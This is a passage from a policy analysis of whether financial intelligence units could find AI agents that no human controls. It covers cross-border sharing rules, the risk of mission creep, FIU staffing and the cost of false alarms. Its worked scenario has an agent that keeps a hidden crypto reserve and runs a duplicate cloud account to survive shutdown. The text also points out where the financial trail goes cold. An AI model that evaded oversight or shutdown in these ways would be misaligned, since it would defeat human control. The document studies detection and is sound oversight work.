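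Unless the providing unit explicitly refuses, the requesting unit may also assume that it can pass the information to the authorities named in its request. Country A could name its AI safety institute and hope for no objection, but that would be a weak basis for a new kind of sharing. This default covers only "competent authorities", and an AI institute is not one unless a law makes it one. Under a new Principle 29, the providing unit is also supposed to state the permitted uses in its reply, so requesting units should less often be able to rely on silence.

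The July 2025 revision added another restriction. Under Principle 41, if other agencies have direct access to an FIU's data, the FIU must store foreign information so that nobody can access it except as the sending FIU has agreed. An AI institute in country A with its own login to the FIU's database would therefore see domestic reports, but foreign ones only with the sending FIU's consent. A program that scanned the database for companies with large computing bills and no wages would likewise have to skip the foreign records unless every country that supplied them gave permission.

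### When only country A has a mandate

Country A's analyst wants country B to share the cloud provider's records, which would show who opened the account, who logs in and whether the same software is running under other names. The analyst also wants the exchange's identity file from country C, along with a list of the wallets to which the company has withdrawn money.

Country B's FIU has no AI mandate, so it probably has no lawful purpose for the inquiry. It also has no way to get the records, because the provider is outside the reporting rules. It could look at the provider's bank account and find the payments from the company, but country A's analyst has already seen those from the sending side. The FIU would still have no way to get the records even if everyone agreed that the company was laundering money, though the police could then seek a court order.

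Country C looks more promising because the reporting rules do cover its exchange. If the exchange has already reported the company, perhaps because its staff doubted that the director was really the customer, country C's FIU lawfully holds a file that it could share with country A for analysis. Country C could still refuse to let the AI institute see it. If the exchange has reported nothing, country C's FIU would need to demand the file, which it probably can't do without a suspected crime. Country A could promise to answer the same kind of question in return, but this reciprocity probably wouldn't give country C's FIU the power to obtain the file.

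The analyst can therefore trace the money only as far as the provider's account in country B and the exchange in country C. Public blockchain records don't show where it goes after the exchange, because exchanges usually pool their customers' coins and an outsider cannot tell which withdrawal belongs to which customer. The sums are small but useful to the agent. The company has at most $6,000 a month left over, and saving that for a year would cover about two months of its computing if the bank in country A closed the company's account.

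Country A can at least send a warning. Principle 26 encourages units to volunteer information to each other, and the recipient does not have to reply. Country C's FIU would then know that one of the country's exchanges held the reserve of a company with nobody in charge, and would have to check what its own law allowed it to do.

### When countries A and B both have one

If country B passes a similar law that only widens its FIU's remit, little changes, because the unit still can't get records from the cloud provider. Country B also has to let its FIU demand records from cloud companies, or let another agency demand them and share them with the FIU.

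With both powers in place, the request works much as one about money laundering would. Country B's FIU asks the provider for the account records. Suppose they show a second customer account, in a different name, that starts up the same software whenever the company's own machines go idle. That would be far stronger evidence than anything in the bank data. It would suggest an agent that can keep running after one account is shut, which is close to Level 3 in the scheme of Qu and colleagues. Country B's FIU sends the finding to country A and states in its reply that the AI institute may see it.

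The second account pays its bills from a cryptocurrency wallet funded from the exchange in country C. The trail stops again there, one step further than before but at a worse point, because this money pays for computing that never appears in the company's own accounts. Country C's FIU still has no power to ask the exchange who controls the money. Country A also needs country B's authorisation to forward country B's findings in making its case, though country B would presumably give it.

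The process is also slow for a target of this kind. Principle 28 encourages units to send at least a partial or negative answer within 30 business days, or six weeks. The company would spend about $47,000 on computing in that time. An analyst can mark a request as urgent but must justify it. Since July 2025, the Principles have also directed units to set up an emergency framework for time-sensitive threats, but none of these provisions gives a unit powers it lacks in its own country.

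Experience with ordinary crime suggests that a legal power to share would not be enough either. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) reports the findings of an October summit in Vilnius of about 170 people from public agencies, banks, technology firms, charities and universities. They found that FIUs receive reports they cannot match across borders, and that no institution is responsible for working out who controls a cryptocurrency wallet, which is the step where the company's trail ends.

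### Ways round the gap

If the analyst suspected money laundering, countries B and C would have to help, so the obvious course is to look for an underlying crime. The most likely one is a false entry in the company register, but that produces no obvious proceeds to launder, so the suspicion would be weak. Principle 38 would also limit use of the answer to the stated purpose, so the police could use it against the director but the AI institute would still need consent. Worse, many small firms have some mistake in their filings, and analysts who routinely needed a crime to get foreign records would start treating those mistakes as crimes. Foreign units would eventually notice, and this would damage the trust on which they exchange information.

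A new offence of operating an AI system that nobody can stop would be more honest, but it would not clearly bind anyone abroad. The Principles do not specify which country's list of predicate offences counts. If country C had no such offence, it could say that passing on the file fell outside its own anti-money-laundering provisions.

Agencies other than FIUs can also exchange information across borders. Under Principle 22, an FIU may answer a foreign authority that is not an FIU, such as a police force, through an intermediary, and the authority must make clear who the information is for and why. Police would normally need to have opened an investigation first. Financial supervisors can also cooperate under Recommendation 40, so those in countries A and C could compare how a bank and an exchange both accepted the same director. The purpose of this cooperation is to supervise firms' defences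 against money laundering, so it might lead to a fine for poor checks but would not produce a file on the agent.

Security services exchange information under arrangements that the Egmont rules do not govern, and a service that regarded the company as a threat might be able to act even if no crime were involved. This is probably the fastest route and the hardest for outsiders to check. The restrictions on records that FIUs have already shared would still apply, because Principle 38 covers dissemination to any other authority. Country C's service would have to get the exchange's file under its own powers.

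Bilateral agreements fit the texts better. The Charter refers to exchange on the basis of "reciprocity or mutual agreement", and an independent FIU should be able to sign a memorandum with a foreign unit on its own. Countries A and B could use one to agree what counts as an AI-risk signal, give standing consent for their AI institutes to see the results, and set a reply time much shorter than six weeks. A memorandum cannot give an FIU powers that its parliament has withheld, so country C would have to change its law first. Ten countries would need 45 bilateral agreements, so a single agreement among the few countries that host the largest cloud companies and exchanges would be more practical. Principle 17 allows for multilateral arrangements, though it describes them as tools against money laundering and terrorist financing. A group agreement looks like the most realistic option for the next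 few years, but an agent could move its reserve to an exchange in a country outside the group.

### Amending the FATF standard

Only a change to the international standard would put pressure on nearly every country at once. Arnold (2026) proposes one in *Algorithms of Evasion*, a paper published in May for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The paper examines how states such as North Korea and Iran might use AI to pay for weapons of mass destruction. It recommends that the FATF update Recommendation 1, on assessing risk, and Recommendation 15, on new technologies, to say explicitly that countries should assess how vulnerable their financial sectors are to autonomous AI agents. Arnold's reason is that current national assessments of proliferation financing focus on human actors and don't account for the speed and scale at which agents can work.

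The proposal would help with the company only indirectly. A country that carried out the assessment would have to ask whether its banks and exchanges could recognise an agent, and its FIU would have good reason to study the subject. But the assessment would still be about agents that commit or assist financial crime. It would not give any FIU the power to request a law-abiding company's file, or remove a foreign unit's grounds for refusing consent. To close the gap in country C, the FATF would have to change Recommendations 29 and 40, and the Egmont Group would have to revise its Principles to match.

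Two of Arnold's other recommendations are closer to the problem. One is that governments should require cloud providers to verify the identity of customers who rent enough computing to run networks of agents. The provider in country B would then hold a proper identity file, although it would name the same director as the bank's file. The second account, in a different name, would be harder to open. The other recommendation is a standard under which any AI agent that connects to financial systems carries a digital token linked to a verified person. The company's agent could carry the director's token, so the check would show that somebody had signed for the agent but not that this person could stop it.

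Before Arnold's paper came out, the FATF (2025) agreed a "Horizon Scan" at its October 2025 plenary. This survey of emerging risks warns that criminals can exploit generative AI and AI agents. Arnold welcomes it as a start that the FATF still needs to put into practice. The FATF did not do so at its first plenary after the paper's publication, in June 2026. Its account of that meeting lists one change to the standards, an amendment to Recommendation 6 that keeps terrorism sanctions from blocking humanitarian aid (FATF, 2026).

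The FATF's work since then has mostly concerned fraud and cryptocurrency. ANI's *FATF: Criminals Exploit Virtual Asset Regulation Gaps* (2026) describes a July report that identifies AI-enabled scams as a growing risk. The report also found that 83 per cent of the jurisdictions surveyed had passed laws on the "travel rule", which requires exchanges to send identifying details with a transfer. In country C, a second exchange could learn from those details that money had come from the company, but neither exchange would learn who was running the company. Muncaster's *Anti-Money Laundering Watchdog FATF Targets Scam Compounds* (2026) reports that in November the FATF suggested ways to disrupt scam compounds.

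The British presidency of the FATF, which runs from July 2026 to June 2028, has made fraud and cross-border information sharing two of its priorities. A government that wanted Recommendation 40 to cover uncontrolled AI systems could raise it with the FATF. But it would be asking for powers over companies that have committed no crime, and the FATF's members are busy with criminals who steal billions.

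## How financial intelligence remits have grown, and the risk of mission creep

Governments have widened the work of FIUs several times, and adding uncontrolled AI systems would widen it again. The FATF wrote its original standards in 1990 to deal with drug money and extended them to other serious crimes in 1996. Between 2001 and 2012 it added terrorist financing, proliferation financing and tax crimes.

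### Terrorism, weapons and tax

Terrorist financing was the fastest addition to financial intelligence remits. Seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FATF held an emergency meeting in Washington and adopted eight special recommendations. Countries had to make terrorist financing a crime and require banks to report any suspicion that funds were linked to terrorism. Banks, which had mostly looked for the proceeds of crime, now also had to look for legally obtained money intended for criminal use. In the United States, the Patriot Act added intelligence work against international terrorism to the purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act and required the Treasury to extend suspicious activity reporting to securities brokers. In 2004, the Egmont Group added terrorist financing to its definition of an FIU.

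The FATF took much longer to set a standard on proliferation financing. In 2004 the UN Security Council told states to stop anyone funding weapons of mass destruction for non-state groups, and in 2006 it imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran. The FATF took up the subject in 2008 but wrote no binding standard until 2012, when its new Recommendation 7 required countries to freeze the assets of people and firms on the UN's lists. Banks must report what they freeze. The FATF does not require them to report suspicions of proliferation financing, though some countries do.

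Financial intelligence remits grew to cover tax crimes after the financial crisis of 2008. Governments were short of revenue, and scandals over secret accounts in Liechtenstein and Switzerland had made tax evasion a priority for the G20 group of large economies. In 2012 the FATF added tax crimes to its glossary list of offences that every country must treat as predicate offences. Banks already had to report suspected proceeds of crime, so in countries that had previously left tax crimes out, the change extended this duty to the proceeds of tax crimes without creating a new kind of report.

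Proliferation financing is the closest precedent for AI risk. In both cases governments fear a rare but very large harm, and the payments that come before it look like ordinary trade. A front company that buys machine parts for a missile programme pays a real supplier a normal price, much as the company in country A pays for its computing. Terrorist financing is also partly similar, since the money can come from wages or honest donations. But it is a crime only if someone intends the money for terrorists or knows it will reach them, and there may be no such person behind an AI system.

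The comparison with proliferation fails for sanctions lists, because a bank can check its customers' names against the UN's list, but nobody could list an uncontrolled AI system before finding it. Listing it then might still help, because banks and exchanges in many countries would have to freeze the company's money at once, including the reserve in country C.

Sanctions might not work on an AI agent that holds its own cryptocurrency and has no company around it. In November 2024, an American appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction some of the programs behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. The judges reasoned that those programs were not property because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on the service four months later. The ruling concerned the programs rather than the coins passing through them,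 so it is unclear how much it would protect an agent's wallet.

Each of these three additions gave banks a named offence or a list of names to work from. An AI remit that did not depend on a crime would be a larger step, because banks would have only a description of what to look for.

### Political violence

Since September 2025 the American government has put bank reporting to several new uses without asking Congress to change the reporting law. In the White House memorandum *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), known as NSPM-7, President Trump orders the Treasury to trace the money behind domestic terrorism and political violence and to give banks guidance on filing suspicious activity reports about it. Counter-terrorism task forces must investigate funders as well as attackers, and the tax authority must refer to prosecutors any tax-exempt groups that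 finance political violence, even indirectly.

Trump's stated reasons are the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, two attempts on his own life and a rise of more than 1,000 per cent in attacks on immigration officers. American Banker's *Banks weigh 'contradictory' orders on antifa, debanking* quotes Treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying that nonprofits had financed many of the organisations involved and that his department would "follow the money" as it did after 2001. Tracing who paid for an assassination is ordinary police work, and an FIU is well suited to it. FinCEN had already put domestic terrorist financing on its list of national priorities in 2021, under President Biden.

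The critics object mainly to how the memorandum separates political violence from lawful activity. Trump lists "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the views that connect the violence, along with extremism on migration, race and gender. Human Rights First's *Presidential Memo Purporting to Counter Domestic Terrorism and Political Violence* accuses the administration of conflating violence with protected protest, speech and association. A legal analysis on Mondaq warns that even groups that support protests or do civil rights work could face scrutiny, and expects First Amendment challenges.

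American law defines domestic terrorism as crimes that endanger human life and appear intended to intimidate the public or coerce the government. The memorandum cites that definition when it discusses which groups the attorney general may recommend for designation. But elsewhere in it, Trump tells the attorney general to count politically motivated trespass, civil disorder and the publishing of people's private details among the government's terrorism priorities, even though most trespass does not endanger anyone's life.

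The campaign has continued. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Bessent wanted nonprofits to know their grant recipients and to answer for any who were violent. Sanneh (2026), in *Bessent doubles down on 'antifa' crackdown, with stakes for banks*, found no sign of a retreat in July. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks* announces sanctions on Autistici Inventati, an Italy-based supplier of digital tools. Patel (2026), in *Trump Administration Linking Its Domestic Enemies to Foreign Terrorists*, warns that if officials falsely tie American groups to international terrorism, they can use powers meant for organisations like Islamic State against opponents at home.

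### Undocumented workers, charities and payment agents

On 19 May 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14406, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury 60 days to issue an advisory telling banks how to recognise the finances of people working without permission and of their employers. FinCEN (2026) published the advisory jointly with three bank regulators 17 days after the order.

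FinCEN argues that employers who hire such workers off the books evade payroll tax, undercut honest competitors and encourage identity theft. Some of the shell companies that pay the workers also launder money for drug cartels. Banks reported more than $2.5 billion in suspicious activity tied to these payroll schemes in 2025. These are real crimes, and FinCEN had already warned about them in 2023. It says the advisory applies its existing priorities, such as fraud and human trafficking.

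The order and advisory added immigration status. Cooley's *White House Issues Executive Orders Targeting Financial System Integrity, Fintech Innovation* notes that Trump stopped short of making banks check every customer's citizenship. But the advisory encourages banks to consider whether having a taxpayer number instead of a Social Security number affects a customer's risk (Orrick, 2026). Many immigrants use taxpayer numbers to pay their taxes. Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Advisory Raises Screening, Fair Banking Concerns* describes a fear that banks would become "immigration-adjacent screeners", a role they were not designed for.

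Other critics think the advisory is a poor use of effort. *Treasury Urges More AML Monitoring While Shedding Key Transparency Tool, Critics Say* (Novak, 2026) quotes Erica Hanichak of the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for corporate transparency. She said the Treasury's own risk assessment in March had not treated undocumented labour as a major laundering threat, and that the new work could draw attention away from more serious threats.

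At the end of October 2026 FinCEN issued a notice on the misuse of charities and an alert on payments directed by "foreign agents", meaning intermediaries abroad who tell American money transmitters where to send funds. According to EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026), the concern is that these intermediaries can hide who ultimately receives the money and why. That is a conventional laundering problem. FinCEN also cautioned banks against treating all money transmitters as equally risky. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Issues Alert and Notice to Support New Fraud Prevention Measures* (2026) describes both documents as part of a campaign against benefit fraud in Minnesota.

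Charities have more reason to worry about the notice because of what happened after 2001. One of the FATF's special recommendations called nonprofits particularly vulnerable to terrorist abuse. Some governments used it to justify restricting them, and banks closed the accounts of aid groups working in war zones. The FATF dropped the phrase in 2016. Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Warns Banks Over Iranian Regime Abuse of Religious Charities* (2026) describes a separate American alert, from 15 October, whose red flags include charities that openly support the Iranian government. Iran does fund terrorist groups, so the flag isn't arbitrary, but to apply it, compliance officers have to examine a charity's opinions as well as how it moves money.

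### Where the remit has shrunk

Over the same period FinCEN has also dropped a plan to expand record-keeping. On 6 November 2026 it and the Federal Reserve withdrew a 2020 proposal to make banks record customer details for cross-border transfers of $250 or more. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that the threshold stays at $3,000, both for recording those details and for passing them on under the travel rule. 蕃新聞's *美國FinCEN與聯準會撤回加密貨幣旅行規則提案 250美元門檻喊卡* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says FinCEN's reason was that the cryptocurrency industry had changed and the plan needed fresh public comment. It adds that Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, had objected that the lower threshold would have exposed many ordinary people's payments to surveillance.

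A month earlier, FinCEN (2026) had withdrawn two other proposals as part of the administration's deregulatory agenda. One would have made firms verify and report certain transactions with self-hosted cryptocurrency wallets. The other concerned services that mix customers' coins to hide the coins' origin.

None of those proposals had taken effect, so withdrawing them stopped the remit from growing but did not reduce it. Two other changes did reduce it. In August FinCEN made permanent its 2025 decision to stop collecting ownership reports from domestic companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In September it narrowed an order on cash transactions near the Mexican border, dropping some counties in California and Arizona and limiting the order to particular ZIP codes in the remaining counties. The ownership change is still in dispute. Sidley's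 *FinCEN Proposes Changes to Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* describes a lawsuit by several states to stop FinCEN from deleting the records it already holds.

FinCEN has fairly consistently cut back routine collection that applies to everyone while asking for more reports on subjects the president has chosen. For AI risk, this is close to the worst combination. Ownership records and data on private wallets are among the few things that might help an analyst work out who, if anyone, is behind a company like the one in country A. Meanwhile, the government has had practice in aiming suspicion-based reporting at particular groups.

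### How mission creep would work

People who oppose a wider remit usually have a sequence of events in mind:

1. Officials adopt a category so vague that it has no clear edge.
2. They apply it to data they already hold, which costs them little.
3. Hardly anyone finds out when the category catches the wrong people, so nobody corrects it.
4. Banks protect themselves by reporting more customers or closing their accounts.

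NSPM-7 is good evidence that vagueness matters, because its category runs from assassination to trespass and banks have to guess what the government wants. Carleton Goss, a banking lawyer quoted by American Banker, suggested that banks search for customers with documented ties to antifa, because the president had used that word. The June advisory fits the argument less well, because payroll tax evasion and identity theft are well-defined crimes and the government still attached immigration status to them. A precise offence therefore does not guarantee against mission creep. "Outside effective human control" is vaguer than either of those crimes, and officials could stretch it to cover any business that automates heavily.

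There is stronger evidence that agencies can reuse existing reporting systems for new purposes with little effort. American Banker's *Banks effectively deputized in Trump's immigration fight* reports that FinCEN ran software over more than a million old currency reports and 87,000 suspicious activity reports to find new targets. FinCEN then sent notices of investigation to six money transmitters and letters to more than 50 others. To start collecting reports on undocumented labour, it only had to ask banks to type a code phrase into a field on the existing form. Officials can also widen information sharing between banks with little effort. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* describes how a fact sheet issued in June 2026 significantly broadened this sharing to cover suspected fraud.

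Data collected to find uncontrolled AI systems would also be easy to reuse. Debevoise's *Advisory on Financial Crime Risks Posed by “Non-Work Authorized Populations”* (2026) lists some of the advisory's red flags, including a customer with significant business activity but no payroll to match. The company in country A fits that description. If it banked in the United States, a compliance officer might report it for secretly employing undocumented workers, though it employs nobody. A careful officer would notice that software is not among the industries FinCEN names. Conversely, a list of firms that pay no wages, compiled to look for AI systems, would give immigration officers and tax inspectors ready leads.

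Feedback is weak mainly because the reports are secret. Customers can't contest reports they don't know about, and FinCEN's published totals don't show how often banks are wrong. EconoTimes notes, and FinCEN acknowledges, that the $8 billion in the October alert may include lawful payments, failed attempts and repeat filings about the same transactions. Such totals also tend to rise once FinCEN asks for reports on a subject, and officials can then cite the rise as a sign of a growing threat. Morrison Foerster reports a modest improvement in September, when regulators confirmed that banks may discuss the underlying transactions with a customer as long as they don't reveal that they filed a report.

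Feedback works when the people affected know about a measure and can fight it. FinCEN's border order originally made money transmitters report cash transactions above $200. They sued, and the threshold rose to $1,000. The 2020 plan for cross-border transfers went through public comment, met organised opposition and never took effect. Banks had no comparable chance to object to the June advisory, because agencies can publish such guidance without asking for comments. This difference is probably the most useful lesson for an AI remit. If FinCEN could describe suspicious AI companies in an advisory, it could change that description quickly and without public comment.

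There is good evidence that banks are under pressure to report. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would require banks to consider its priorities in their risk assessments. Perkins Coie's *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* explains that a bank could then point to high-quality reports in the president's priority areas as proof that its controls work. A bank that ignored those areas might lose the rule's protection against enforcement for minor failings, so the safe choice is to file.

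The evidence that banks close accounts is weaker, and most of it is prediction. Poorvika Mehra, who advises nonprofits at the Charity & Security Network, told American Banker that the easiest option for a bank is to quietly stop serving the whole category of customers. But the administration is also pressing banks not to drop customers for political reasons. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes reported subpoenas for the names of people whose accounts banks had allegedly closed for such reasons. Goss expected banks to respond by filing reports and perhaps freezing accounts, without closing them outright. Small AI companies have no comparable political protection, so a bank that found their accounts troublesome could turn them away. Founders with large computing bills and no staff would suffer most.

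All of this evidence comes from one country and mostly from one administration. An FIU more independent of its government might have refused some of these tasks, and the Egmont Group's new limits on staff assignments are partly meant to help FIUs do so. Still, a law outlasts the government that passes it, so a legislature should judge an AI remit by what a less careful government could do with it.

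### Safeguards

A legislature could attach several safeguards to an AI remit, starting with a definition in the statute. The FATF set a good example in 2020, when it told countries to assess their risk of proliferation financing. It defined that risk strictly as the breach or evasion of the sanctions in Recommendation 7, which left little room to add other subjects. For AI, the statute could require evidence that software controls the account and that no identifiable person can stop it, and could state that automation alone is not enough. But the American definition of domestic terrorism did not keep trespass out of NSPM-7. A definition is much more useful if the law also forbids the FIU to publish red flags that go beyond it and requires public comment before any change. Consultation would slow changes down, which could matter if AI agents changed their behaviour faster than officials could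 consult.

An expiry date makes a government justify a measure again before extending it. FinCEN's border order now expires on 1 March 2027, and the latest renewal covers less than the previous one. FinCEN has also renewed its order on Minnesota, so an expiry date does not ensure that a measure ends. If a measure continues until the legislature acts to end it, the legislature may never act. Congress wrote a clause into the Patriot Act that let it end the Act's financial provisions by joint resolution from October 2004, but repealed the clause that December without having used it. An AI remit should therefore lapse unless the legislature votes to keep it. Three years would be long enough to learn whether the reports had revealed anything.

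Limits on use address the easiest form of mission creep and are probably the most valuable safeguard. The statute could bar officials from using AI-risk reports for immigration, tax or political investigations, and require them to keep the reports in a separate database that other agencies cannot search. The Egmont rules already require similar separation for foreign records. Exceptions are difficult because if an analyst looking for an AI system finds a fraud with thousands of victims, few people would want the police kept out of it. Requiring a court order for each disclosure would allow disclosure in such cases and prevent bulk searches, although a judge who hears only from the government may not refuse often.

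Auditors could provide the feedback that secrecy prevents. Each year they would take a random sample of reports, find out what the companies really were, and publish the share that turned out to be ordinary businesses. That share will be high at first, since nobody has yet confirmed a case of the kind the remit is meant to catch. A legislature should decide in advance what share it would accept, or the auditors' findings will have no consequences.

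FinCEN already publishes a count of requests under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, which police use to have banks search their records for a suspect. ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026) gives the total as 9,091 requests from late 2002 to 23 June 2026. FinCEN releases the data only as a running total, so readers must compare successive editions to see whether use is rising. An annual count for AI risk should cover the reports received, the companies named in them, the agencies that saw them and the cases in which someone confirmed an uncontrolled system. It should also include the accounts that banks closed after filing, which the banks would have to disclose because the FIU may never learn of them.

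## Whether financial intelligence units have the staff and expertise

Many financial intelligence units already struggle to get through the reports they receive, and a new mandate would send them more. Their analysts also look for signs of crime, which is little help when a company has not committed a crime.

### Staff and workload

American firms made nearly 29 million filings in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. The agency had the equivalent of 259 full-time staff, which works out to about 112,000 filings per full-time position, or about 450 per working day.

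This ratio exaggerates the problem. Many of the filings are routine reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which nobody needs to read unless the customer's name comes up in an investigation. Other agencies also search FinCEN's database directly, as the Congressional Research Service notes. But some of the 259 staff write rules or run computer systems and don't analyse reports.

FinCEN has asked Congress for 42 more posts in fiscal 2027. Twenty would go to reducing the burden of reporting rules and ten to carrying out a new law on stablecoins. Four each would go to AI and data analysis, crimes against children, and placements with law enforcement agencies. The four AI posts are for using AI to find fraud and other crimes faster. The request describes none of the 42 as covering risks from autonomous AI.

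The four new analyst posts for crimes against children give an idea of how many an AI team could expect. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told Congress in September 2025 that the agency receives hundreds of reports a month about alleged child sexual abuse material and online exploitation (*Statement by FinCEN Director Andrea M. Gacki before the House Committee*). AI risk has no confirmed cases, so an AI team would probably get two new analysts at most.

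The UK's FIU received 866,616 reports in the year to March 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report*. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) counts 57,666 of these as requests for consent, in which a firm asks whether it may proceed with a transaction it suspects involves criminal money. Officials have seven working days by law to refuse, and they now take 2.8 days on average, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). The other 809,000 or so reports have no such deadline. A report on an AI-run company would normally be among them, so staff who are short of time would deal with it after the consent requests.

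Switzerland's FIU, the Money Laundering Reporting Office (MROS), has about 57 full-time posts. MROS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 21,087 reports, 39 per cent more than in 2024 and nearly four times as many as in 2020. That is only 370 reports per post, but the Swiss total does not include millions of routine cash reports. Luxembourg's unit has 80 posts, Hong Kong's 100 and the Netherlands' 110. MROS surveyed these three units and three others, and most named growing volumes and limited resources as a main challenge. MROS concluded that hiring alone would not solve the problem.

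In 29 per cent of the Swiss reports, the bank could not say what crime it suspected, up from an average of 24 per cent over the previous five years. MROS, the Swiss financial intelligence unit, has to research each of these in depth to work out what the crime might be. AI-risk reports would need the same research, even though many would involve no crime.

### Germany's backlog

Germany's FIU fell behind on its reports despite its size. In March 2019 it had 185 permanent and 227 temporary employees, according to the Deutscher Bundestag (2019), the German parliament, and the government planned to expand it to 475 posts. This made it larger than its counterparts across Europe. Even so, by May 2020 its "information pool" held 282,584 reports, according to Germany's data protection commissioner, the BfDI. Staff had judged some of these to be of little value and had not processed the others.

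In early 2022 the head of Germany's financial intelligence unit, Christof Schulte, told parliament that it had no backlog. Freshfields' *How the FIU's innovation and risk-based approach are tackling money laundering* (2022) reports that he gave much of the credit to a new AI system, FIU Analytics. Later that year officials admitted that about 101,000 reports, all rated relevant to a known risk, were unfinished. Schulte resigned. Vedrenne's *Amid Deep Skepticism, German Officials Claim Success Against STR Backlog* reports that the unit then put 120 employees on the backlog full time and reduced it to under 38,000 in a little more than a month.

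The true backlog was higher, because another 188,860 reports had no clear status. The German government's June 2023 answer to parliament, *Unbeantwortete und weitere offene Fragen zu Missständen bei der Financial Intelligence Unit*, gives the total as 289,823. By then the unit had passed 27,091 of them, or about 9 per cent, to prosecutors. None concerned terrorist financing. Most of the backlog therefore probably had little value, but some of it was useful. Investigators got direct access to the database in August 2022 and opened 1,135 reports over the following months, 1,120 of them from the backlog.

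The finance ministry received monthly statistics throughout and noticed nothing wrong. It said it could check only whether the FIU's analysis was lawful, because international rules protect the unit's independence. That independence helps prevent mission creep, but it also makes a failing unit harder for outsiders to spot. A legislature that added AI risk to an FIU's work would want a published count of unread reports.

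Germany's unit later seemed to return to normal under a new head, Daniel Thelesklaf, according to Vedrenne's *German FIU Rights Ship, Reconciles with Law Enforcement*. It has also worked with Germany's financial regulator to tell banks what they need not report, and FIU Deutschland's *Jahresbericht 2024* credits this with a fall in reports in 2023 and 2024. But reports rose 41 per cent in 2025 to a record 374,693, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*, while the number of analyses the unit sent out fell 24 per cent to 67,024. The unit says it chose to spend more time on riskier cases. This policy is sensible for fighting crime, but an AI-run company with no victims would rank near the bottom.

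### How many reports anyone uses

FIUs measure the use of reports in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. In FinCEN's 2024 survey, 89 per cent of the American police and regulators who had searched its data said the data led to the detection and deterrence of illicit activity, but the survey does not cover reports that nobody opened. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires the US government to collect data on how reports contribute to leads and prosecutions. In the UK, reports contributed to 36 per cent of the value of assets denied to criminals in the financial year ending 2023, according to the UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report*.

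Switzerland's figures are the most useful because they follow individual reports. Of the reports that arrived in 2025, 4,414 (21 per cent) went into cases that MROS sent to prosecutors in the same year. Four huge cases accounted for 3,500 of these reports, and without those cases the share is about 5 per cent. More of the 2025 reports will go into later cases, since the 2025 cases also used 1,907 reports from 2024 and a few from before 2021. An old report can become useful when a newer one matches it, which is a fair argument for sending AI-risk reports to an FIU even if its analysts can do little with them at first.

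Reports produce few results even when the recipients act on them. In 2025, German prosecutors sent the FIU 41,743 notices of case outcomes, about 96 per cent of which concerned dropped proceedings. The FIU replies that investigators often use its work to pursue the underlying crime instead. This is plausible, but PayTechLaw finds no solid data on how often it happens.

Terrorist financing may be the best guide to how an FIU handles a rare danger. MROS received 114 reports about it in 2025, which had led to five cases for prosecutors by the end of the year. The most common trigger for these reports was a news story about the customer. Banks seem to recognise rare threats largely because someone else has already named the person involved, which has not happened with the company in country A.

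### A hypothetical false-alarm calculation

Suppose that AI agents run 2,000,000 accounts at a country's banks, and that 20 of these accounts are outside human control. The banks use a screen that catches 90 per cent of the uncontrolled accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others. These numbers are invented, and the error rates are optimistic for a screen that nobody has been able to test on a real case.

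The screen catches 18 of the 20 uncontrolled accounts. It also flags 0.5 per cent of the remaining 1,999,980, which produces about 10,000 false alerts, so only one alert in 557 would be real. If each alert takes three hours to review, the reviews would take about 30,000 hours, or about 17 staff-years at roughly 1,750 hours per employee per year.

The workload depends heavily on the error rate and the review time. An hour might be enough to read a bank's file. Twenty hours would give an analyst time to get the cloud provider's records and speak to the director.

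| Controlled accounts wrongly flagged | Total alerts | Staff-years at 1 hour each | At 3 hours | At 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1,018 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 12 |
| 0.5% | 10,018 | 5.7 | 17 | 114 |
| 2% | 40,018 | 23 | 69 | 457 |

Half the alerts would be real only if the screen wrongly flagged no more than about one controlled account in 111,000. The calculation also assumes that banks know which accounts AI agents run. If banks had to screen 20 million business accounts to find the same 20, a 0.5 per cent error rate would produce 100,000 false alerts, which would take about 170 staff-years to review at three hours each.

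The basic case would cost a little over $4 million, based on 17 staff-years and the roughly $242,000 a year that FinCEN spends on pay and benefits per post. That is roughly $230,000 for each uncontrolled account that the screen caught, which a government that took loss of control seriously might think cheap. The government could also charge industry for the work. The UK already has an economic crime levy, which officials expect to raise around £225 million a year from April 2027, according to the government's *Economic Crime Levy Annual Report*.

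A bigger difficulty is that each of the 17 reviewers would see a real case only about once a year. A reviewer who has closed 500 files on harmless start-ups is likely to close the next one too, and would usually be right. If there were no uncontrolled accounts, which may well be the case today, the reviewers would do the same work and find nothing, and officials would have examined the finances of 10,000 customers whose accounts were under control.

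Any agency that used this screen, whether a security service, an AI institute or a joint unit, would get the same 10,018 alerts. Handing the first review to the banks would shift that work to them without reducing it.

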